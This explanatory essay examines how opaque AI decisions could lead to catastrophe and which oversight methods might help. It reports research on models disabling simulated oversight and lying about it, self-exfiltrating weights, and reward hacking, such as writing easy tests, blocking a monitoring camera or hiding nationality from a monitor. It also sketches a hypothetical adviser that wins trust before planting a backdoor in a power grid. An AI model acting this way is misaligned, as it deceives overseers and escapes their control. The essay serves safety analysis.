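*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard that requires more than a person's presence. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and others must be able to trace it to somebody who understood it and could influence it. In the book's example of failure, an Indian ration shop using the national identity system Aadhaar denied someone food. The system did not respond to India's constitutional commitment to feed people, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

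### Believing what one cannot check

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe experts without being able to check their claims. If a patient has good reasons to think that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the patient has good reasons to believe it, even without understanding the evidence. Relying on one's own judgment instead would be less rational, because an amateur is more likely to be wrong.

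Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or fully vouched for everyone else's part. If people believed only what they could personally check, they would have to reject much of modern science.

Hardwig's argument applies only partly to AI. In his examples, people have the evidence, even if it is spread across 99 of them. When an AI system makes a decision that nobody can follow, it may be that nobody has the evidence. Trust can still be rational in such a case. We trust a thermometer, which has no reasons for its readings, because somebody has compared them with known temperatures. But a one-off decision such as a pension reform can't be checked this way.

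Hardwig emphasised in a later article (1991) that relying on an expert means relying on the expert's honesty as well as their competence. A patient normally has some evidence about a doctor's honesty too, because the doctor works among people and institutions that make dishonesty risky.

One safeguard is that other experts, including rivals, can catch an expert's mistakes. A surgeon's colleagues can notice a bad operation, and an economist can make a career out of refuting a famous rival. AI systems from different companies could check each other in the same way if they don't share the same blind spots, but copies of a single model tend to share them.

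Human experts also tend to share some of our interests. A pilot is on the same plane as the passengers, and a government's pension adviser will probably draw a pension. Shared interests are far from a reliable safeguard, since financial advisers have often recommended whatever paid them the highest commission. But regulators know to ask about commissions, whereas nobody can look up an AI system's aims.

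An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence or go to prison. An AI system can't suffer either penalty in any ordinary sense, though courts can make its developer pay, which gives the developer a reason to test it. But fear of a lawsuit may not help much if the developer doesn't know what goal the system is pursuing, and no company could pay for a national catastrophe. The official who approved the system's decision may also take the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

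### Persuaded or deferring

An overseer who approves an AI system's plan may have deferred to the system or been persuaded by it, and an observer may not be able to tell which. Suppose two ministers sign the same flood plan. One says, "I can't judge this, but the system has been right about the last 40 floods." The other has read the system's explanation and now believes they understand why the plan is good.

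If both ministers then learn that somebody faked the record of the 40 floods, the one who deferred should withdraw their approval at once. The one who was persuaded may see no reason to, because they think they judged the plan on its merits. They are right if the explanation was sound. But if the system is just very good at persuading people, they are worse off than their colleague, who at least knows that nobody has checked the plan.

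The two cases also need different protection. Independent checks of the system's record help a minister who defers. They help less if the minister feels they understand the plan. In that case, a waiting period or a second adviser arguing against the plan might be better protection. The two cases can also combine, for example if a system persuades people that its record is better than it is.

The argument's fourth premise therefore doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion. The managers in Sotala's example deferred because the system's advice had never been wrong.

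### Good results and the right to rule

Suppose a region defers to an AI system in planning its hospitals, and survival rates rise. The plan closes one village's hospital, and when the villagers ask why, the health minister can only reply that the system is usually right.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions can be illegitimate even if their results are good, because the people they affect must be able to understand how officials reach them and take part in the process. Opaque algorithms threaten both. The villagers can't object that the system has misjudged the winter roads, because nobody can tell them whether it considered the roads at all.

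Danaher builds on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same objection would apply to a superintelligence, even though it would be correct more often than any human expert.

People who judge governments only by results will reject this, and they have a reasonable case. If the old plan would have let 200 more people die each year, it is hard to tell their families that having a procedure people could understand was worth those deaths. Voters already live under decisions few can follow, such as a central bank's interest rates, and most people consider central banks legitimate.

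But a central bank's governors can explain their reasons to other economists, who can attack them in public, and a parliament that dislikes the results can change the bank's mandate. A parliament could also vote to use an AI system for hospital planning and review that decision every five years. This would answer much of Danaher's objection if people could tell at each review whether the system was doing well. They could probably judge survival rates this way, but not a thirty-year pension plan.

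A minister's approval adds less. If the minister can't give a reason for the decision either, the villagers can still vote the minister out, but they are no better able to understand or contest the decision than if the system had made it alone.

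## How could decisions that nobody understands lead to catastrophe?

The region that deferred to an AI system on its hospitals ended up with better survival rates, although its minister couldn't explain the plan. So a decision that nobody understands isn't necessarily harmful. To cause a catastrophe, it has to be seriously wrong, because the system either has the wrong aims or made a mistake. The stakes also have to be very high, and people have to find out too late to reverse the decision.

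Usually at least one of these conditions fails. A bad tax does harm, for example, but the next parliament can repeal it. All of the conditions could hold if a misaligned system used its abilities to take power, or if competition pushed institutions to delegate until people had no influence left. They could also hold if a system that shared its overseers' aims made a mistake that nobody could notice.

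### A takeover that begins with good advice

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the most dramatic of these possibilities. According to the outline of its reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth. Its intelligence would not determine its final goals (the orthogonality thesis), but whatever they were, it would probably try to acquire as many resources as possible (the instrumental convergence thesis). A system built to win chess tournaments and one built to cure malaria could both use more computers, and neither could finish its job if somebody switched it off.

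This shows only that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it almost certainly would, because developers can't write goals directly into a modern AI system. Developers instead train the system until it behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) adds that training might not remove systems that seek influence. Such a system would also do well on its training tasks, because people give more influence to systems that do well. If developers favour systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence.

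Christiano thinks this outcome is very plausible but says he doesn't know how often it would happen. Developers train a system by changing it gradually, so it may learn to do roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, accepts that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments have some logical foundation, but objects that people often discuss them as if they showed that disaster is likely and not just possible. This seems fair as a criticism of the two theses. Arguments about training, such as Christiano's, come closer to showing that misalignment is likely, though they don't establish a probability either.

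Suppose a misaligned system advises an energy ministry. For three years its advice is excellent, because a good record is the quickest way to get more authority. It then recommends building several large data centres and letting software balance the national grid. Both lower bills, and the system answers every doubter persuasively. It also designs the new control equipment, which works well in tests but contains a backdoor that no engineer recognises. Eventually nobody can switch the system off without blacking out the country, and it no longer needs anyone's approval.

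The ministry might have evaluated each proposal correctly. The data centres were worth building, and the software did balance the grid better than people had. But the officials didn't foresee the position the system would be in once all the proposals were carried out, much as a novice chess player sees a lost rook but not the attack that comes ten moves later. Strategy therefore contributes the most to a takeover. The system also needs persuasion while it depends on people's permission, and invention once it needs equipment of its own.

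People have the best chance to intervene before they give the system much authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the danger is affected by how critical the systems an AI touches are, what resources it can reach, and what it may do without asking. An AI adviser that can't operate a power grid itself has to persuade somebody at every step. It also helps to deploy fewer systems and put more human work into each. Christiano agrees in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, though he thinks some risk would remain.

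Some laboratory evidence supports this worry. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to new servers. But the researchers set up these situations, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

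If increasingly capable models kept turning down chances to deceive people or gain unnecessary access, that would be evidence against the takeover scenario. Researchers can test for this, but models now regularly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The results would be convincing only if the models couldn't distinguish the test from real use.

### Losing influence without an opponent

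People could also lose control without any system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies and states could prosper while most people did not.

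The process begins with sensible choices. A company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system does it faster and better, then does the same with hiring and investment. Competitors that insist on human review fall behind. To see how this could work, suppose that companies that delegate start with 10% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 5%. After $t$ years, the delegating companies' share is

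$$\frac{0.1 \times 1.2^t}{0.1 \times 1.2^t + 0.9 \times 1.05^t}$$

which is 62% after 20 years and 86% after 30. No cautious company has to change its mind for this to happen. The cautious companies are also more than four times as large as when they started, so their managers might not feel that they have lost anything.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can't even meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

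Governments might try to stop this by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. But citizens would then have less power over the government, because they would depend on it for money and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less reason to listen to their citizens.

People might not notice the harm because the measures they rely on would still look good. *What failure looks like* contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. A police force run by an AI system could reduce reports by preventing burglaries, or by making crimes hard to report and convincing residents that they are safe. If nobody can understand how the system makes decisions, officials have little besides the reports to judge it by. They can improve the measure when they catch such a trick, until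 the tricks become too complicated for them to recognise.

Planning ability also matters most in gradual disempowerment, but here it means ordinary skill at running a company or a ministry. Persuasion can keep customers and voters content, and new inventions can raise living standards enough to hide people's loss of influence. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

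People could intervene while they still have votes, wages and the ability to strike, but there may be no obvious moment to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as involving many systems and no single defining event. A government that discovers a coup knows it has to act that day, but it would find it much harder to tell which year's productivity gains had gone too far.

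Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. If AI systems did far more of the work for a decade while wages held up and companies with careful human review stayed competitive, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The software company that let nine times as many changes through without human review fits the early part of the theory, but the extra unreviewed changes don't show that its managers lost control.

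### A harmless gas

A well-meant decision can have terrible effects because nobody knows which question to ask. Some early refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement that was neither, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam as well.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later. The layer is now slowly recovering.

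Midgley's team had tested for the dangers they knew about, but nobody in 1928 understood the upper atmosphere well enough to test for damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that the world had been lucky. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, severe ozone loss could have spread around the world by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

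An honest AI system could make a similar mistake. Suppose it designs a coating that makes crops resistant to drought. The coating passes every safety test. Other AI systems review the design and approve it, because they learned from the same research and make the same false assumption about soil bacteria. Farmers then use the coating on most of the world's wheat. By the time the soil begins to fail fifteen years later, the coating is in nearly every wheat-growing region.

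Invention causes most of the harm here, but a mistaken strategy could cause similar harm, for example if every central bank followed the same flawed plan. The system doesn't need superhuman persuasion, because its good record is enough to make people trust it. People may also get worse at spotting mistakes as they rely on it. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

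People could intervene more easily than in a takeover because an honest system wouldn't resist. Farmers could keep some fields untreated, and if anyone found the problem, the system would help fix it. For this reason, unnoticed errors are probably the most likely of the three dangers to occur on a small scale, and the least likely to end in permanent loss of control. Regular audits of old AI decisions could test whether the worry is justified. If auditors with newer tools found hardly any serious mistakes that had survived for years, there would be less reason to fear those still hidden.

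### A century of progress in ten years

All of these dangers get worse if technology changes faster than people can respond. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research. The amount of human research grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI systems become about ten times cheaper to run each year for the same quality of work, while the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together these allow

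$$10 \times 2.5 = 25$$

times as much AI research effort each year. This hardly matters while AI does a small share of research, but would matter a great deal once AI did as much as people.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require about 600 times as much total research effort by the end of that decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

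The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of this argument, because extra researchers can't make a drug trial run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for this, and that researchers could get much more out of existing data and simulations. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Institutions that take years to write a regulation would struggle to keep up with even a third of that pace.

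In one thought experiment, the events after 1925 happen ten times faster. The United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting to build one, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

In a takeover, speed gives people less time to catch a misaligned system before it becomes hard to remove. In gradual disempowerment, a company that pauses to review its AI system's decisions falls behind sooner. Unnoticed errors also accumulate. If the world takes one irreversible decision a year and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is

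$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Making the same 100 decisions in ten years doesn't change that number, but it leaves far less time to learn from one mistake before making the next. CFCs were in use for decades before anyone discovered that they damage the ozone layer. At ten times the pace, industry could introduce several centuries' worth of new chemicals in that time.

Faster research could also reveal mistakes sooner. Molina and Rowland found the threat to the ozone layer by reasoning from known chemistry, 11 years before anyone reported the hole in it. An AI system might have found it much earlier, provided the basic facts about the atmosphere were available.

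MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of the hardest problems can be left to better AI systems later, but not all. Some will arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence does. Others can be solved only beforehand, for example by an agreement between countries to share power. A government has a reason to sign while it doesn't know who will develop superintelligence first, but may not once it has superintelligence itself.

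### Will rivals, factories or voters stop it?

AI abilities may not all become superhuman at the same time. Persuasion is already ahead of strategy in the available experiments, and a system that can persuade people to give it access to a power station may not know how to run one. This is a good objection to the takeover scenario, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require several abilities working together over long periods. Clumsy early attempts would also warn people, although *What failure looks like* raises the possibility that if people fix every small failure efficiently, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Uneven abilities are less reassuring about honest mistakes, since a system that is brilliant at invention but unable to persuade anyone could still design the wheat coating.

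Rival AI systems might expose each other. If one company's system hid something in a power grid, another company could win a contract by using its own system to find it. Christiano compares such defences to an immune system and argues that they work only while the defenders can outthink the systems they are looking for. People would have to automate the defenders too, and those might also seek influence. In his worst case, many systems behave well until a war or cyberattack weakens society, then stop cooperating at about the same time because each has more to gain from the chaos. Rivals would still make secret plans riskier, especially if developers trained them separately. But rivalry would not protect people from gradual disempowerment, because competition causes it.

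Slow construction gives people time to intervene only if they know what they are building. A superintelligence without a body couldn't build a factory on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people would have to help build the first advanced robots, so industrial growth would start fairly slowly. But a system that gives advice already has people to act for it. In the energy ministry example, human builders put up the data centres and human engineers installed the equipment.

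Institutions might adapt to AI, as they have to earlier technologies. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although workers, voters and governments have often fought over new technology. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse its spread, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

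Jedlička is probably right that people would resist losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider such resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and expect countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. Workers know when they have lost their jobs and can organise, but citizens who can't tell whether an AI-written law hurts them may campaign against the wrong one. Jedlička also thinks that society's reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption, so his argument doesn't imply a safe outcome.

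A few people who control an obedient AI system may be a greater danger than a disobedient system. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army and police force would remove this check. Making AI systems follow instructions would prevent a takeover by the systems but could make a takeover by the people who control them easier.

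A coup can happen without incomprehensible decisions, because the dictator may understand exactly what the army is doing. But people who can't follow a government's AI-designed plans would find it harder to spot a coup in preparation. The dictator may also lose control. Christiano imagines leaders who still have formal authority but discover one day that the automated institutions don't carry out their orders.

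### How worried are the experts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It calls the loss active when the systems undermine oversight and passive when people rely on AI too much. The report mostly analyzes the active kind.

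In February 2026, the report said that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It said that agents at the time lost track of long tasks and showed deceptive behaviour mainly in laboratory settings. That assessment now seems somewhat dated, because in the attack on Hugging Face five months later, agents harmed a real company during what was supposed to be a test. But people could still stop and investigate the attack, so it was far from a permanent loss of control.

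The report gives no probability of its own. It says some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. The experts disagree about how capable AI systems will become, whether those systems will tend to undermine control, and how much access people will give them.

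Surveys show wide disagreement about the risk. In the largest, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A separate group of participants estimated the chance of that outcome resulting specifically from people being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. The higher figure makes little sense if taken literally, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The researchers take the danger seriously, but their exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

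People with good forecasting records were less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. AI has since progressed faster than superforecasters predicted, which is a reason to discount their low estimate, though they could still be right about whether people can control AI.

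In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts that tried to explain why experts disagree about the risk from AI. Those surveyed fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the experts who worried least tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

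## What could keep AI decisions open to human judgement?

Most proposals for keeping AI decisions open to human judgement sacrifice some of what an AI system could achieve, the range of tasks it can take on, or the speed at which people adopt its decisions. For example, an energy ministry that feared a takeover beginning with good advice could refuse every plan its engineers didn't understand, but it would then reject some excellent plans along with the dangerous ones. A few proposals try to make the overseers more capable instead.

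### Approval before the results are in

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, even when the reward comes much later. AlphaGo could learn moves as strange as move 37 because it was rewarded for the wins that followed them. A system that advises a ministry could likewise learn to weaken the ministry's checks if doing so made its later plans score better.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that ignores those later rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, ordinary training favours the step with the highest expected total

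$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

(sometimes with a discount for later rewards). MONA favours the step with the highest

$$r_t + a_t$$

where $a_t$ is how useful an overseer expects the step to be, judged before its results come in. Suppose the ministry's system proposes to move the grid's control software into its own data centre. It earns only what the engineers think of that idea today. If they see no point in it, the system gains nothing from a benefit that would have appeared three years later. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the engineers.

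The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested this in three small experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

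In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

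The third experiment was a simple computer game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. When trained with MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

Training with MONA sacrificed little of value in these experiments, because the lost reward came from cheating. A more serious loss would be good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained this way would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37, and might be unable to.

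Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the stakes. Suppose an opaque plan gains £1 billion if it works and loses £50 billion if it fails. If the chance of failure is $q$, refusing the plan is the better bet whenever

$$50q > 1 - q$$

which means whenever $q$ is above about 2%. An overseer who can't evaluate the plan will rarely be able to rule out a 2% chance of failure. In Go, where a bad move costs only a game, refusing would make no sense. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought in early 2025 that the harm such systems could do was still limited.

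MONA also leaves the system with a reason to win approval for each step. A superhuman persuader could do that by making a convincing case for a bad step, and the MONA paper acknowledges that letting a system argue for its proposals makes this kind of cheating more likely. The method also doesn't help if a single step can do the damage, so overseers would have to approve plans in pieces small enough to judge.

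They would also have to keep results out of their judgement. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the hidden nationality came back. But people naturally learn from results. An engineer who has seen ten approved steps work will probably check the eleventh less carefully. The original study left open how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the box experiment, returns to that question.

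### The price of a readable solution

Developers can also train a system to write answers that people find easier to check. OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

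The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which had to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round they trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution, so the wrong ones had to become subtler to convince it.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check, even though a small model, not a person, checked them during training. By the end they were as readable as the original model's solutions and correct much more often, but still less accurate than those of the model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

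The tax might be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second turn the solution into a readable justification. A sound justification is useful even if the first model reached the solution by different reasoning, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, whose argument differs from the proof the computer checked. But an overseer would learn little from it about why the system preferred one plan to another, which matters if the system may be misaligned.

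A harder problem is that the training needed known correct answers, which nobody has for pension reforms. The training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power. Better settings might have fixed this, but the researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the training to work. People may one day be further behind a superintelligence than that verifier was behind the large model.

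If making an AI's answers checkable makes them even slightly less accurate, a company that skips this step can sell more accurate answers than its rivals. Its customers may not notice that nobody can check the answers.

### Proofs about a model of the world

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory of how bridges work, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use this history to argue that powerful AI systems need more than testing. They want developers to supply a guarantee with three parts:

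- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The third part works much like the proof checker Lean. An engineer with a proof that a drone will never leave a certain area doesn't have to understand how the drone's software chooses its route.

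The approach isn't general, because people can specify where a drone may fly far more precisely than they can specify what counts as a fair pension. The world model is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of something like the world economy by hand, and suggest that AI systems could help write it in a form that experts can audit. An overseer who couldn't evaluate the AI system's plan would then have to evaluate its model of the economy, which may be no easier.

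They reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, partly because a ministry could reuse a well-audited model for hundreds of decisions. The guarantee is still only as good as the model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee covering $n$ steps holds with a probability of at least

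$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If a thirty-year pension plan has a 0.1% chance of error each month, its chance of running the full term without an error is $0.999^{360}$, or about 70%. To calculate this, somebody has to know that the monthly chance of error is 0.1%.

They also reply that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so an accurate model of the world must be possible. That seems right, but the model might exist only as billions of numbers inside the system, where no expert could audit it.

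AI systems have become far better at writing proofs since 2024, but models of societies that people can check have not improved comparably. Guarantees therefore look most promising for software, chips and machines. For public policy they remain a proposal, and a government that limits itself to decisions with guarantees could lose ground to one that takes AI advice on everything.

### An adviser with no stake in its advice

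Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants AI advisers to have no goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and explains its estimates, but doesn't pursue aims in the world. It could help scientists, warn about actions other AI systems propose, or help researchers build more capable systems safely.

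The Scientist AI design differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways. First, ordinary models learn to imitate what people write, which may include imitating their motives. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record statements as claims, for example that a newspaper claimed interest rates would fall, and leave the system to work out whether they were true. Second, its training would never reward it for what happens after people hear its predictions, so it would have no incentive to steer people.

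Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a mathematical argument. Training could produce many different predictors, and a few of those would be dangerous. The researchers show that, under their assumptions,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that $R$ is tiny because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that $C$ is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

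The argument covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes. In 1928, a Scientist AI with no hidden goals might still have called CFCs safe. The proof also assumes a reliable way to separate claims from facts in the training data, which the researchers specify but haven't built. And as with guaranteed safe AI, people have to check the model of the world, or at least its track record. If the system gives a plan a 2% chance of disaster, a minister who can't assess that figure has to defer to it.

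Bengio considers it really important that an AI used as a guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This creates another difficulty, because developers would then have to train a Scientist AI on the same scale as the most powerful commercial systems. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop it, started with about $30 million. In September 2026 Canada committed 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany €100 million to the project, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

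Customers may still prefer an AI agent that does the work to a predictor that only makes predictions about it. They could use the predictor to block the agent's dangerous actions, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover the safety of that combination.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many AI systems already write down part of their reasoning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere want developers to preserve this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They argue that current models need it as working memory for hard problems, so a model planning something complicated will often have to write down some of the plan. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. An automatic monitor can look for such passages and block the action.

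Developers could easily destroy this advantage. Heavy training on results alone may make a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Training it to write acceptable-looking reasoning may teach it to leave out what people would object to. New designs may let models reason without writing anything.

Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well a monitor can use the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. For instance, a company might return to an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to read. They make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, since public embarrassment could push companies to train models to write reasoning that only looks safe.

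Measurement is the easiest of these requests to meet. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another language model rate whether a reader can follow a model's written reasoning and whether it includes what is needed to reach the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that to show a system is safe, developers would also need evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe with reasoning it never writes down.

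OpenAI published such measurements for GPT-6 Astra and released the model even though they showed a substantial decline. That is compatible with the recommendations, which ask companies to weigh readability against other considerations. A promise always to preserve readability might be unwise, since Korbak and colleagues think that training a model's reasoning directly could sometimes make the model safer. It would also be hard to keep if a rival's model got better answers by reasoning in a form people couldn't read.

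Being able to read an AI system's reasoning probably helps people more with detecting bad intentions than with judging a plan. A monitor might catch a system writing that it will hide a backdoor in the power grid, but a minister judging a pension plan would still have ten million words of reasoning to read.

### One region first

If people can't tell whether a plan is good, they can at least adopt it slowly. Suppose a hospital plan for ten regions has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost £1 billion in each. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected loss of £1 billion. If the government tries it in one region first, and a flaw has an 80% chance of showing up during the trial, the expected loss falls to

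$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.2 \times 9) = £0.28 \text{ billion}$$

In return, the other nine regions have to wait for the benefits if the plan is good.

A trial helps only if it lasts long enough for the flaw to appear. A one-year trial would not reveal that a wheat coating ruins the soil after fifteen years. The government must also be able to undo the decision. The EU's AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems can reverse a system's output, but a ministry that reverses its decision to close a hospital may find that the surgeons have moved away.

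AI companies can release a model in stages and test it at each stage. In November 2026, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that companies test models before and after release, but that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and President Trump later presented a voluntary accord that encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to, though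 OpenAI said it was finalising contracts.

OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, including Korbak and Balesni, who led the paper on chains of thought. The two believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

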